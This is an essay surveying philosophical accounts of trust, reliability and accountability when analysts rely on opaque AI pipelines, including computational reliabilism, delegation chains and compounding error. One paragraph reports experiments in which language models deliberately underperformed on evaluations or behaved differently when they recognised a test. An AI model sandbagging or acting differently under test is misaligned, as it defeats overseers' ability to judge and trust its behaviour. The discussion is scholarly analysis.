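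Koskinen concludes that the accepted explanation of why scientists may depend on one another does not cover their dependence on AI, and that no satisfactory replacement exists. She does not conclude that scientists should stop using AI or that its results are unreliable. She also limits her argument to cases in which AI output is used to justify a claim, and sees no problem if a model suggests a hypothesis that scientists then test by other means. Her argument therefore applies to an analyst who believes the pipeline's report as it stands, but not to one who uses the pipeline to find the right page and then reads the figures herself.

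### Whether dependence on a machine requires trust

One reply is that reliable instruments do not need to be trusted. Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek hold that scientists may rely on opaque computation if tests, track record and other outside evidence show that it consistently gives good results, a position known as computational reliabilism. Koskinen agrees that this describes what many scientists do, but objects that the position treats trust and reliance as the same and does not address responsibility.

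That objection is only as strong as the reasons for wanting trust, and some of those reasons apply mainly to people. A scientist with an excellent record may falsify data when her career is in danger, and her past results give little warning of it, so her colleagues have to trust her. A code tool that divides one number by another has no such motive, and if nobody alters it, it will do the same thing tomorrow as it did today.

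Language models are less straightforward. Tomašev and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on an evaluation or recognised that they were being tested. Most present systems arguably have no hidden aims. But if a component behaves differently under test, its test record is a poor guide to its behaviour in use, as with the dishonest scientist. Trust in Koskinen's sense wouldn't help, because the component cannot be held accountable for what it does. Better tests might help, especially ones that look like ordinary work.

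Value judgements are a more serious difficulty for the reliabilist. Suppose the extracting model has to read a badly printed table. It can return its best guess or leave the field blank, and the better choice depends on how much worse a wrong figure is than a missing one. Its developers never considered this table, and the model cannot defend its choice. The analyst's firm can still set a general rule, such as leaving the field blank unless the model can identify the line and the column, and test how often the model follows it. Someone is then accountable for the rule, even though nobody foresaw every case. This meets part of Koskinen's concern, as long as people can identify the important choices in advance.

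Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that, researchers reported, could identify criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95 per cent accuracy. A judge who sentenced someone on that basis would violate the person's rights, however accurate the network was, so reliability is not enough to justify a court in acting on a system's output. The case is weaker evidence that reliability is not enough to justify believing the output, because most of the objections concern the treatment of the accused and would stand even if the reported accuracy were correct.

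### Who can answer for an opaque component

AI can also be described as something between an instrument and a colleague. Koskinen develops this idea from Ronald Giere, who argued that a large instrument such as the Hubble Space Telescope forms one system with the people who operate it. In his view, the whole system produces the knowledge, but only the people are agents, because only they can deserve praise or blame. Koskinen says that when the system includes an opaque AI application, nobody fully understands the part that produces the results. The application becomes a "quasi-agent" because scientists accept its results much as they would a colleague's, but it cannot take responsibility for them. She regards this as a description of the problem, not a solution.

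Giere's requirement may be easier to meet than Koskinen allows. In the passage she quotes, he says that people can often determine whether equipment is working correctly. They can do this without knowing everything that happens inside it. Psychiatrists prescribed lithium for decades without an agreed explanation of how it works. Manufacturers and regulators still had to answer for its safety, and they could because trials had shown what it did to patients. Similarly, a supplier can take responsibility for an extracting model if it knows how often the model misreads accounts and which kinds it misreads most. The supplier's responsibility is then informed, even though it lacks the complete understanding Koskinen asks for.

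Durán and Pozzi's survey of the main attempts to make sense of trust in AI helps to test this. They define trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", which philosophers identify as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. Some writers attribute to AI systems a weak form of agency that could supply this factor. Georg Starke and colleagues compare such systems to a type of Berlin door key that its user cannot remove without locking the door. The key helps to enforce a rule of the house, so in a thin sense it acts. Durán and Pozzi doubt that this is the right kind of agency for trust, and the doubt seems well founded, because a key cannot be held accountable.

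Andrea Ferrario and colleagues drop the moral element from trust. On their account, a doctor begins to trust a diagnostic system when she has checked it for a while and then relies on it without checking further. Durán and Pozzi ask why this is anything more than reliance. Still, the account shows a difference between the doctor and most components of a pipeline. If she is justified in no longer checking, it is because she checked first. The writing model in the running example uses the code tool's margin without checking it from the first day, so any initial period of checking has to come from the people who assembled the pipeline.

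Two other accounts put the responsibility on people. According to Philip Nickel, a doctor who lets a system answer certain questions can properly expect it to work as intended, but its designers and developers are obliged to make it do so. Margit Sutrop argues that trust in AI is always trust in the people and institutions behind it. Durán and Pozzi object that these people cannot always foresee what a system that learns will do. This objection is close to Koskinen's and has a similar answer. Developers need not foresee every error to be responsible for testing the system, limiting its use and telling users where it fails.

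One practical reason to keep responsibility with people is that companies could otherwise escape blame by pointing to the supposed autonomy of their software, a warning that Durán and Pozzi attribute to Joanna Bryson. If the analyst's supplier could blame "the agent" for misreading the accounts, the supplier would have less reason to find out why it happened.

### Person and machine as one agent

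Koskinen also considers whether a scientist and an AI application could together form a single agent, for which the scientist takes responsibility. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow agents of this kind but require the human to be able to notice and respond when something goes wrong. Koskinen doubts that users of opaque AI can do this. Researchers have printed a small, brightly coloured patch that led image classifiers to label a picture as a toaster, whatever else was in it. A scientist would notice if a classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but she might miss an error that looked more ordinary. Most errors in accounts look ordinary, such as a cost figure taken from last year's column, which is in the right currency and about the right size.

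Andy Clark thinks no such monitoring is necessary. People do not monitor how their own memory works, and he sees no reason to demand more of a tool that has become part of someone's thinking. Koskinen replies that science demands more, even of memory. Historians do not accept a recollection as proof, and a scientist who has an idea for reasons she cannot explain must still support it with evidence that others can examine. When a claim comes from an opaque AI application, scientists may have no such independent evidence to offer.

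This is her best argument, and the running example shows where it applies. The manufacturer's accounts are available to anyone, so the analyst can publicly justify the margin in an hour or two without mentioning the pipeline. But if a model predicts from thousands of variables that the manufacturer will default next year, no document contains the answer, and the analyst's case for believing the prediction rests entirely on the model's track record.

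Clark's proposal has a further problem. He and David Chalmers said that a tool counts as part of a person's mind only if she accepts what it provides more or less automatically. Koskinen points out that computer scientists do not treat opaque AI this way. An analyst could meet the condition by ceasing to question the reports, but that would not make her better justified in believing them.

### Responsibility from A to B to C

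Scientists who trust a colleague usually know who she is, but in a delegation chain, the person at one end may never learn who did the work at the other. Suppose the analyst's firm, A, buys reports from a reporting service, B, and B's system has a specialist service, C, extract the figures. A has a contract with B but not with C.

Tomašev and colleagues explain how errors get through such a chain with a term from management theory, the "zone of indifference". This is the range of instructions that a person who accepts an authority carries out without thinking about them. In current AI systems, safety training and built-in instructions set its limits, and a model generally complies with any request that does not break a rule. If the analyst asks for "this year's" margin, B may take that to mean the calendar year and C the company's financial year. The request is harmless, so no rule applies,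 and the misunderstanding passes down the chain and back up. Each agent then acts, according to Tomašev and colleagues, as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor".

One proposal is that agents should be able to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous, and should then question the sender or ask a human. But if agents interrupt an analyst too often, she will start to approve their requests without reading them. The number of interruptions should therefore, under this proposal, depend on how uncertain the case is and how much is at stake.

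They also propose that B monitor C, since A cannot easily do so, and send A a signed statement about the quality of C's work. A then checks B's own work and uses the statement to check that B verified C's part properly. A trusted third party could certify that B is competent to monitor others. Liability follows the contracts. If C's error costs the firm money, the firm claims against B. B cannot excuse itself by blaming C, but it can then try to recover its loss from C.

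In a long chain, responsibility may still become too diffuse to assign. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", fixed points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. They also want a permanent record of who delegated what to whom, and they want agents to delegate a task only if somebody can verify the outcome precisely, splitting it into smaller tasks if necessary. For example, B might ask C for the page, line and column of the cost figure as well as the number, so that B's system could look it up.

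These are proposals for future systems, and the paper reports no trial of them. Their main weakness is that a signature proves who made a statement, not whether it is true. If B checked only that C's figure appears somewhere in the accounts, it will sign in good faith even if the figure comes from last year's column. The firm will then have a signed statement but no better grounds for believing the margin. Reputation has a similar weakness. As Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can build an excellent record by accepting only easy tasks.

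Who bears the liability also matters. A model has no money to lose, so a claim against B is in practice a claim against the company that runs B. That is reasonable if the company can test and improve the system. But sometimes the blame falls on a person who has no real control over the outcome and is there to absorb it. Tomašev and colleagues call this person a "moral crumple zone", a term they borrow from Madeleine Elish. The analyst would be one if her firm gave her five minutes to sign off each report and later held her responsible for the margin. Her signature would give the firm someone to hold accountable without making the report more accurate.

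### Accountability and justification

Comparing two equally reliable sources helps show whether accountability is part of what justifies a belief or only helps keep sources reliable. Suppose two pipelines make equally few errors on manufacturers' accounts, and the evidence for this is equally good. One supplier must pay for any mistake, while the other has disclaimed all liability. An analyst who knows all this has as much reason to believe the margin one pipeline reports today as she would if the other reported it. She may prefer the first supplier because her firm could recover a loss, but that gives her no additional reason to think the margin is correct.

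People can also be accountable without being reliable. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist in Britain for more than 20 years without a medical qualification before a court found her guilty of fraud. She was a responsible agent and eventually had to answer for what she did, but this did not make her earlier diagnoses more reliable.

So accountability is best understood as a way to keep sources reliable, not as part of what justifies relying on them. A defender of the necessary trust view could object that the imaginary comparison assumes too much, because the analyst has to learn the two error rates from somebody. If the supplier ran the tests, she depends on it to report them honestly, and Koskinen's reasons for needing trust between people fully apply. This objection is correct, and it gives accountability an indirect role in the analyst's justification,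 because the prospect of a penalty for false test results is evidence that the results are true. She needs someone to be accountable for the testing, which is possible even if nobody can explain every step inside the model.

Accountability also affects how long a good track record remains useful. A supplier that has to pay for errors has a reason to retest the pipeline after changing the retriever and to warn customers if the results are worse. A supplier that doesn't have to pay may say nothing, which would leave the analyst in the same position as her counterpart whose retriever changed overnight.

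## Justifying the output of a system nobody can inspect

Even with full access to a language model, the analyst could not check its answer by retracing the steps that produced it. A model with ten billion adjustable numbers performs roughly twenty billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it produces. Repeating that many by hand, at one operation per second, would take more than 600 years. Scientists faced the same problem before language models existed, with simulations of the climate or of an epidemic that involve far more steps than anyone can follow.

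### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called such processes epistemically opaque. By his definition, quoted in *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018), a process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. An element is relevant if it bears on whether the result deserves belief. Opacity can therefore differ between people and change over time. The retriever in the running example is opaque to the analyst but perhaps not to the engineer who wrote it.

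A process is essentially opaque to a person if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all of those elements. Durán and Formanek take "impossible" to mean impossible for a human being, whose time and mental capacity are limited. It cannot mean logically impossible, since there is no contradiction in someone following twenty billion steps.

They distinguish two reasons a person may not know the steps. She may have no access to them, as when a supplier keeps its model on its own servers. Or she may have access but be unable to survey them, meaning that she can't check each step against a set of rules in a finite time. Downloading the model would solve the first problem but not the second.

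This leads to a sceptical argument. A mathematician is justified in believing a theorem because she can check every line of the proof. If a computation justifies its result in the same way, a person must survey its steps to be justified in believing the result. Nobody can survey an essentially opaque process, so nobody is justified in believing what it produces. Belief in most results of scientific simulation would then be unjustified, as would belief in the margin in the analyst's report.

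Durán and Formanek reject the premise that justification requires surveying the steps. Language models provide a further reason to reject it. Each line of a valid proof preserves truth, so checking the lines also checks the theorem. But checking the multiplications inside the extracting model doesn't check its answer, because they are all correct whether it returns this year's cost figure or mistakenly returns last year's. Someone who spent 600 years checking them would learn that the computer had worked properly, but not whether the margin was right.

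Julian Newman argues that opacity is a symptom of bad engineering, and that software with a clear modular structure is not opaque. Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering also creates opacity, since a programmer who uses a module is not supposed to need its internal details. Newman's point still has some value for pipelines, because an engineer can record what each component passes to the next even if nobody can follow what happens inside it.

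Another option is to have a second program explain the model's output, for instance by listing the parts of the input that influenced it most. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends such explanations as a source of ideas for scientists to test, but also lists evidence of their weakness. Many popular methods give unstable explanations, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some widely used ones can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Such an explanation therefore needs its own evidence before it can support the analyst's belief.

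### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek's alternative, computational reliabilism, adapts Goldman's theory. A person is justified in believing a proposition about the results of a computer simulation if that belief results from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Formanek expect much of the account to extend to other uses of computers, as long as suitable methods exist for establishing reliability.

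So far this is Goldman's view applied to a narrower kind of process. S need not show that the simulation is reliable in order to be justified in believing p, but Durán and Formanek add that anyone who claims it is reliable must give reasons, and that the methods behind those reasons must be reliable too. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start from a random arrangement of households. If the random number generator is faulty, the results are not trustworthy, however good the rest of the simulation is.

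They admit they cannot say where this chain of reliable methods ends. The analyst can end it by comparing a sample of reports with the accounts herself. If a model predicts which companies will default, the chain ends when somebody waits to see which do.

### Four sources of reliability

Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a computation is reliable. They consider some stronger than others but offer no way to measure the difference.

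*Verification* determines whether a program correctly implements the mathematical model behind it, and *validation* determines how well that model represents the world for its intended use. An engineer can verify the code tool in the running example because it has an exact specification, which is to subtract the cost of sales from revenue and divide by revenue. No such formula exists for finding the right cost figure, so the only option for the extracting model is to validate it by comparing its figures with ones that people have read from the same accounts. The prototype that presented AMD's revenue as NVIDIA's shows why both matter. Its validator did something close to verification, but nothing compared the answer with NVIDIA's accounts.

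*Robustness analysis* means building several models with different structures and checking whether they give the same result. If they do, the result is less likely to be due to one model's assumptions. Durán and Formanek describe how Marco Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One represented individuals and their contacts, while the other divided the population into areas linked by travel. Their predictions of when the epidemic would peak were very close, but the second simulation's estimate of the share of people affected was 5 to 10 per cent higher, which the researchers traced to its simpler assumptions about who meets whom.

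Agreement of this kind is good evidence only against errors that the models don't share. Ajelli's simulations started from identical initial conditions, so a mistake in those could have made both wrong. A robustness test of the pipeline might replace the retriever, use another developer's model for extraction, or give the models the same accounts with the columns in a different order. Running the same pipeline ten times would not count as one, because the method requires differences in structure.

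*A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations* covers the record of a technique as well as a particular system. The analyst could consider how well other firms' pipelines have retrieved documents and extracted figures from them. Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a good history in one field may fail in a very different one. The record also includes failures such as the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses, which Durán (2025) cites in *Beyond transparency*. Its makers had tested the software too little, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism. A pipeline that returns a number even when it cannot read the table also reports errors poorly.

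*Expert knowledge* is a weak source by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic. It carries more weight where data for validation are scarce, as in climate science. Experts supply the assumptions in a model and judge which results are plausible. In the running example, an accountant would decide whether depreciation belongs in the cost of sales and what range of margins is normal for a manufacturer. Using that range, the accountant would catch an incorrect margin of 400 per cent but not one of 46 per cent.

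### The 2025 version

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán extends the theory from simulations to algorithms in general, especially those that learn from data. The new definition is stricter in one respect. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if, *and only if*, the algorithm is reliable. Its developers must also have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of "reliability indicators", which fall into three groups:

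- *Technical performance* includes error rates, validation, and tolerance of new kinds of input.
- *Computer-based scientific practice* concerns whether the algorithm properly implements the concepts and theories of its field. The pipeline should calculate gross margin as accountants define it.
- *The social construction of reliability* covers debate, replication and testing by the people who use or study the results. For the pipeline, this could include complaints from other analysts and tests by people outside the supplier.

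Durán also says that reliability is a propensity, not merely a track record. A propensity is what a system would usually do if an appropriate range of cases came up. When a supplier changes the retriever, the pipeline keeps its track record. But if its propensity to give true answers falls far enough, the analyst is no longer justified.

Durán argues that accuracy is not enough, using the example of a network that classified faces as criminal or non-criminal. To check that it was not merely fitting noise, its developers retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and it did no better than chance. Durán objects that nothing in the network connects facial features with any accepted theory of crime. His conclusion is right, but a simpler form of reliabilism also supports it. The developers knew how well the network separated the photographs they had collected, but had little evidence of how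 well it would classify photographs of other people. Durán himself doubts that its accuracy would hold on a larger and more varied set. Background theory helps because it gives a reason to expect success beyond the tested cases.

### Rare but grave errors

Humphreys raised an objection to all theories of this type in a 2020 talk. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates it with a face-recognition system that forensic experts use to identify suspects. The system has an excellent record but then places an innocent person at the scene of a crime. One error in thousands of cases barely changes the success rate, but Humphreys thinks it can still be serious enough that people should stop regarding the system as a source of knowledge.

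Durán accepts that this is a real problem and replies that an error calls for a different response depending on its origin. If it was a random fault, the system's users were merely unlucky and need not change their assessment. If it was systematic, one of the reliability indicators was at fault, in one of three ways:

| Origin of the error | Durán's example | His proposal | A counterpart in the pipeline |
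|---|---|---|---|
| Random fault | A numerical slip that differs from run to run | Run the system at least twice; an identical error suggests a systematic fault | The extracting model misreads a digit once |
| An indicator that holds only in some conditions | Face recognition that works on bare faces but not on people in masks | Suspend the assessment until the old conditions return or the system can handle the new ones | Companies adopt a new layout for their accounts |
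| An incorrect indicator | Facial measurements as a sign of criminality | Replace the indicator when a better one becomes available | A check that the figure appears somewhere in the accounts |
| A missing indicator | A drug-misuse score that counted prescriptions for a patient's pets as her own | Let the relevant community debate the output and, if necessary, override the assessment | Nobody tested companies with nearly identical names |

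Rerunning a step to test for random faults works better for ordinary software than for language models, which usually generate text partly at random. A model that is systematically weak at extracting figures from badly printed tables might misread a given table in only a fifth of its runs. After a misreading, a second run would probably give the right figure, and the analyst would wrongly attribute the error to a random fault.

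A larger limitation is that all four proposals apply after somebody has noticed the error. Cross-checking would have caught the mistake about the pets' prescriptions, but Durán concedes that cross-checking every output would defeat the purpose of having the system. He recommends it for critical outputs, such as a warning that a patient is misusing drugs. This helps when the output looks alarming, but a margin of 46 per cent does not look alarming.

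Humphreys's objection combines two concerns that are easier to answer separately. The first is that a single error can be evidence of a wider flaw, beyond its effect on the success rate. If the pipeline reports another company's margin, the analyst learns that no component checked the company's name in any report she has received. She then has good reason to lower her estimate of the pipeline's reliability after only one mistake. The second concern is the harm an error does. An innocent person's arrest is terrible, but the amount of harm does not by itself show that the next identification is more likely to be wrong. It may show that people need better evidence before they act.

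### Ariane 5 and the range of cases

Durán's most instructive example is the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in 1996. Its guidance software reused modules that had worked well in the earlier Ariane 4. One of them converted the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, whose maximum is 32,767. Because Ariane 5 flew differently, its velocity value exceeded that limit. The conversion failed, the rocket veered off course, and about 37 seconds after launch it began to break up and destroyed itself.

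The input to the conversion was correct. Goldman's standard of conditional reliability considers only cases with true inputs, and by that standard the module had a perfect record on Ariane 4. It failed on Ariane 5 when it received a true input larger than any it had handled before. A component's conditional reliability is therefore relative to a range of inputs, and a new system can change that range even if nobody alters the component.

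The same thing can happen in the pipeline. Suppose the extracting model always takes the first column of figures, and it did well in tests because the retriever supplied only accounts that put the current year first. The supplier then improves the retriever so that it also finds accounts from countries where the previous year comes first. These documents are authentic and are the ones the analyst wanted, but the extracting model returns last year's cost from them.

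Rerunning the software after a failure does not help much when the first failure destroys the rocket, as it did with Ariane 5. Durán treats this as a case of an incorrect indicator and says that formal verification would have detected the fault. The claim is plausible for a number conversion, because an engineer can state its limits exactly. But nobody can list in advance all the kinds of document a language model can read correctly.

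Ariane 5 also illustrates what philosophers call the generality problem, the question Goldman left open of how broadly to describe a process. The fatal conversion belongs both to "conversions on Ariane rockets", which have a high success rate, and to "conversions on Ariane 5 at full speed", which have a low one. Durán follows William Alston in saying that a reliable instrument gives good results over "an appropriate range of cases", but offers no general rule for what makes a range appropriate. He quotes Stefan Buijsman's view that reliabilists need a method for determining this.

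Whether the analyst is justified can depend on the choice of reference class. Imagine that her firm has checked 400 reports and found 26 wrong, an error rate of 6.5 per cent. Of these reports, 300 were about manufacturers, and only 6 of those, or 2 per cent, were wrong. But 30 of the 300 were about manufacturers that had revised the previous year's figures, and 5 of those, or 17 per cent, were wrong. If today's report is about a manufacturer that has also revised its figures, it belongs to all three classes. The class could be narrowed until it contained only today's report, but then the error rate would be either zero or 100 per cent, and nobody could learn which without checking the report.

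In practice, the analyst can use only classes that she can recognise before she knows the right answer and that contain enough cases to estimate an error rate. Thirty reports are barely enough, since 5 errors in 30 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6 to 35 per cent. A cautious policy would be to use the highest error rate among the classes that meet both conditions. This doesn't settle which class is correct, but it prevents her from choosing a broad class because its average error rate is low.

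Durán notes that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had a good reputation in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched local doctors' judgement. Doctors can also be wrong, so the disagreement is imperfect evidence that Watson erred. But a success rate from American hospitals was not enough to justify a Danish patient's belief in its advice.

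### A criticism from medical statistics

Durán and Karin Jongsma applied computational reliabilism to medical AI in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. *Response* (2026) replies that the article's foundations are technically unsound. It objects mainly that Durán and Jongsma treat AI and machine learning as a single thing, confuse an unexplained correlation with opacity, and ignore the methods economists, biostatisticians and epidemiologists already use to handle uncertainty and work out causes.

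The complaint about correlation rests on a real distinction between an opaque calculation and an unexplained disease. Anyone can follow a formula with three variables, yet it may predict a disease for reasons nobody understands. But a theory that looks for evidence outside the algorithm can accept this distinction. The reply disputes Durán and Formanek's description of the problem more than their proposed solution. Its own recommendations begin with rigorous validation and transparent performance measures, which is close to what they recommend.

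Causal inference is a more substantial addition. Durán's *Beyond transparency* discusses a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The prediction was statistically accurate, but physicians had wrongly assumed that the model compared patients who received the same care. Care differed with the patient's background, so a hospital that sent asthma patients home because of their low scores could remove the treatment that had kept their risk low. No success rate on past patients would reveal this. The problem matters to a firm that asks a pipeline what would happen if it raised its prices, but not to an analyst who only wants to know a margin.

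### The user as part of the process

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept the basic idea of computational reliabilism but think that Durán and Formanek assess the wrong thing, because a belief comes from a computation together with a person's interpretation of it. If a rescue robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while one who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. Both see the same output, but perhaps only one of them is forming beliefs reliably.

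Schmidt and Blatt therefore distinguish the computer's reliability from that of the human and computer together. The difference can be large. Suppose 95 of every 100 reports from the pipeline are right, and a new employee believes them all, so 95 per cent of her beliefs are true. An experienced analyst has learned to distrust reports on companies that have revised their figures. She sets aside seven reports, four of them wrong and three right, and believes the other 93. Of these, 92 are right, or about 99 per cent. The drawback is that she has no belief about the other seven companies until she has looked at their accounts.

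Schmidt and Blatt argue that a process must be more reliable when the moral stakes are higher, and they support this with a well-known example. Someone remembers that her bank opens on Saturdays and decides to come back then to pay in a cheque. If a delay would cost her only a small fine, most people would say she knows the bank will be open. If a delay would be disastrous, many would say she doesn't know until she has checked, although her evidence is the same. Philosophers call this effect of practical stakes on knowledge pragmatic encroachment.

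Others hold that the stakes affect only what it is reasonable to do. On their view, she knows in both cases or in neither, but she should check before risking a disaster. The firm can set a threshold for action without resolving this dispute. A trade that gains G if the reported margin is right and loses L if it is wrong is worth making on average only if the probability that the margin is right exceeds L/(G + L). If the gain is $1 million, the threshold is 90 per cent for a loss of $9 million and 50 per cent for a loss of $1 million. This calculation counts only money, and a firm that could not survive the loss would want a higher threshold.

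Most users cannot estimate these probabilities. Schmidt and Blatt's main example is a robot that helps emergency crews find radioactive material. Hundreds of developers may have contributed to its software, and a police officer who operates it cannot judge their work. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that most users, and most people affected by such systems, must rely on certifiers, institutions that test systems by recognised standards and are themselves scrutinised by experts and the public.

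A certifier would need what Schmidt and Blatt call a "construction model". It lists the main parts of the system, how they interact, which problems the developers expect in use, and what they have done about them. Certification therefore requires some transparency about the design, but nobody has to follow the computation. The certifier must also examine the users' training. The robot's radiation map works for solid objects, so an officer who does not know this could wrongly conclude that a contaminated laboratory is safe.

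In the analyst's case, a certificate would list the retriever and models the supplier had tested, the kinds of accounts used in the tests, and what her firm must teach its staff. It would be good evidence only about the versions tested. Since suppliers can replace a model overnight, a certificate without a rule about updates could stop being useful evidence soon after it is issued.

### When the AI alone is not reliable

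In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue that good procedures can compensate for a poor system if the user counts as part of the process. They assess the whole protocol, meaning the fixed rules by which a person consults an AI system and reaches a joint answer. On their view, a third party, such as a patient or a manager, is justified in accepting that answer if the protocol is reliable for the task, even if the AI alone is not.

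Ferrario and colleagues give the example of Jack, a mathematics student who uses a free language model that often makes plausible mistakes. He asks it to show its intermediate steps and try alternative calculations. He also tests unusual cases and compares the results with his textbook. He corrects many of its errors, and using it sometimes leads him to notice his own. A classmate who has forgotten his homework therefore has some reason to accept the answers Jack and the model reach together. Ferrario and colleagues still rate the protocol's reliability as low overall, because nobody has tested the model properly for this task and no institution supervises how Jack uses it.

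To be reliable despite a weak AI, a protocol must limit the AI's influence on the final answer, so that a wrong output does not pass through automatically. Signs of trouble must trigger closer scrutiny or review by someone else. The person needs enough skill to recognise errors and the authority to override the system. Somebody must also monitor the results over time and reassess the protocol when the software changes. A protocol in which a hurried analyst approves every report has none of these protections, even though her firm could describe her as the human in charge.

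Ferrario and colleagues treat measured complementarity as especially useful evidence. A person and an AI achieve it if they make fewer or smaller errors together than either makes alone. This standard is only relative, so a pair can meet it and still be unreliable, as when the person is wrong 40 per cent of the time, the AI 50 per cent and the two together 35 per cent. A pair can also be reliable without it. In another of their examples, a forensic examiner and a voice-recognition tool are both so accurate, within the conditions for which the tool has been validated, that working together improves the results very little.

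A firm also cannot assume that adding a person will help. Ferrario and colleagues report a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of more than 100 experiments. People with AI assistance often did better than people alone, but on average they did not beat whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. In prediction tasks they did significantly worse. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence did not reliably solve the problem. These averages cover many protocols, so a particular one may do much better, but its designers need to test it on cases where they know the right answer.

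They also need to account for the extra effort. Ferrario and colleagues propose dividing the improvement over whichever party does better alone by the extra effort it takes, then comparing the result with a minimum set by the institution. Suppose the pipeline alone gets 4 margins wrong in every 100, the analyst alone gets 6 wrong in the time she has, and together they get 1 wrong. If working together adds ten minutes to each report, the firm avoids three errors for every 1,000 minutes of her time, or one about every five and a half hours. The firm may find that worthwhile before a large trade but not for a routine newsletter.

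## How reliability changes along a chain

According to Goldman, a conditionally reliable process that starts from justified beliefs produces another justified belief. That belief can be the input to another such process, and so on without limit. But each imperfect step adds some risk of error, so after enough steps the final belief may be more likely false than true, even though it is still justified under Goldman's rule. The same holds for a pipeline if we treat its components as stages in the analyst's own reasoning.

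Goldman also requires a derived belief to have the right kind of cause. Suppose the code tool gives the writing model a margin of 40 per cent, but the model writes "40 per cent" only because that margin is common in its training data. The report matches the calculation but doesn't depend on it, so the chain has a gap even though every number is correct.

### Risk over many steps

Suppose each step is correct 98 per cent of the time when its input is correct, and any error makes the final answer wrong. If the steps fail independently, the chance of a correct final answer is 0.98 raised to the power of the number of steps.

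| Steps | Chance that the final answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 |
| 5 | 0.904 |
| 6 | 0.886 |
| 20 | 0.668 |
| 35 | 0.493 |

If the firm in the running example adds a sixth component, a model that translates the report for its Tokyo office, the chance that the whole chain is right falls from 0.904 to 0.886. An AI agent that searches, opens documents, reads them and calculates before it answers could realistically take twenty steps. For a chain of that length to be right 95 per cent of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.7 per cent of the time.

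The conflict between Goldman's rule and this arithmetic resembles the preface paradox, which the philosopher David Makinson published in 1965. The author of a long history book has checked every claim in it and is justified in believing each one. But she knows that books of this length nearly always contain mistakes, so she is also justified in believing that at least one of her claims is false, and she says so in the preface. If the book makes 300 claims, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is about 5 per cent.

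The author can accept this because a wrong date in chapter two need not affect chapter nine. The analyst is in a worse position because, unless errors happen to cancel, the margin is right only if every earlier step was right. Believing the margin is therefore like believing that the whole book has no mistakes.

One response is to drop the rule, which in the case of the book means denying that someone who is justified in believing each of two claims is always justified in believing both together. That denial is plausible, but it does not solve the problem for a chain. Each component may take a single input, so no claims are combined and the risk comes from the step itself. A valid deduction from one premise, carried out correctly, adds no risk because the conclusion is at least as probable as the premise, but reading a figure from a table is not a deduction of this kind. To stop the risk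 from accumulating, one would have to deny that fallible steps pass on justification at all, and most of what people believe through reasoning would then be unjustified.

Another option is to keep the rule and add a threshold, so that a belief is justified only if the whole process behind it is right often enough. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the five-step report passes and the translated one fails. Any cut-off will separate some cases that are nearly alike, so that is not a strong objection to this one. It is more awkward that the analyst can be justified in believing each of two margins but not in believing both together. If each margin has an independent 92 per cent chance of being right, each passes, but the chance that both are right is only 85 per cent, which is below the threshold.

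On a graded view, justification comes in degrees, and each fallible step reduces it slightly. The translation then lowers it by less than two percentage points, and there is no threshold to cross. This view fits pipelines best because the difference between 0.99 and 0.91 matters to the analyst, and a plain verdict of "justified" would obscure that difference. But it doesn't settle whether she may write "the margin is 40 per cent" without qualification. The firm still needs a threshold for that, but it can set one according to the stakes, as it would for a trade.

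### Chains of witnesses

In 1699, the journal of the Royal Society printed *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, an anonymous essay that scholars now attribute to George Hooper. The essay calculates how reliability falls along a chain of reporters, and it expresses trust as a sum of money. Suppose a man hears that he has gained £1,200, and he would pay up to £200 to insure himself against the news being false. The news is then worth £1,000 to him, or five-sixths of what it would be worth if it were certain. If he hears it instead from a second, equally reliable reporter, who heard it from the first, it is worth only five-sixths of five-sixths, or about 69 per cent, of the full sum.

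Hooper noticed that the credibility of a report passed from person to person follows the arithmetic of compound interest. At 6 per cent a year, a sum payable in twelve years is worth about half as much today. A report that keeps 100/106 of its credibility each time someone passes it on loses about half of it after twelve tellings. If it keeps 100/101 each time, losing half takes about 70 tellings.

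Reports handed down over centuries were a sensitive subject for the church. The clergyman Edmund Gibson, in *Letter 0601*, sent Hooper's essay to Hans Sloane for publication and worried that a recent article in the same journal had given an advantage to "Deists and Atheists". Hooper's results were more comforting. He supposed that the copies of a written text could last a century or more before anyone had to make new ones, and that the text would keep 100/101 of its credibility each time it was recopied. A single line of copies would then take at least 7,000 years to lose half of its credibility. If ten separate traditions agree, and each alone gives only half of certainty, together they give 1,023/1,024.

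The second result assumes that the traditions make errors independently, which is doubtful for language models that learned from much the same text. The first result applies more easily to pipelines. A component can go back to the original if it receives the accounts along with the figure. Otherwise, it depends on a retelling.

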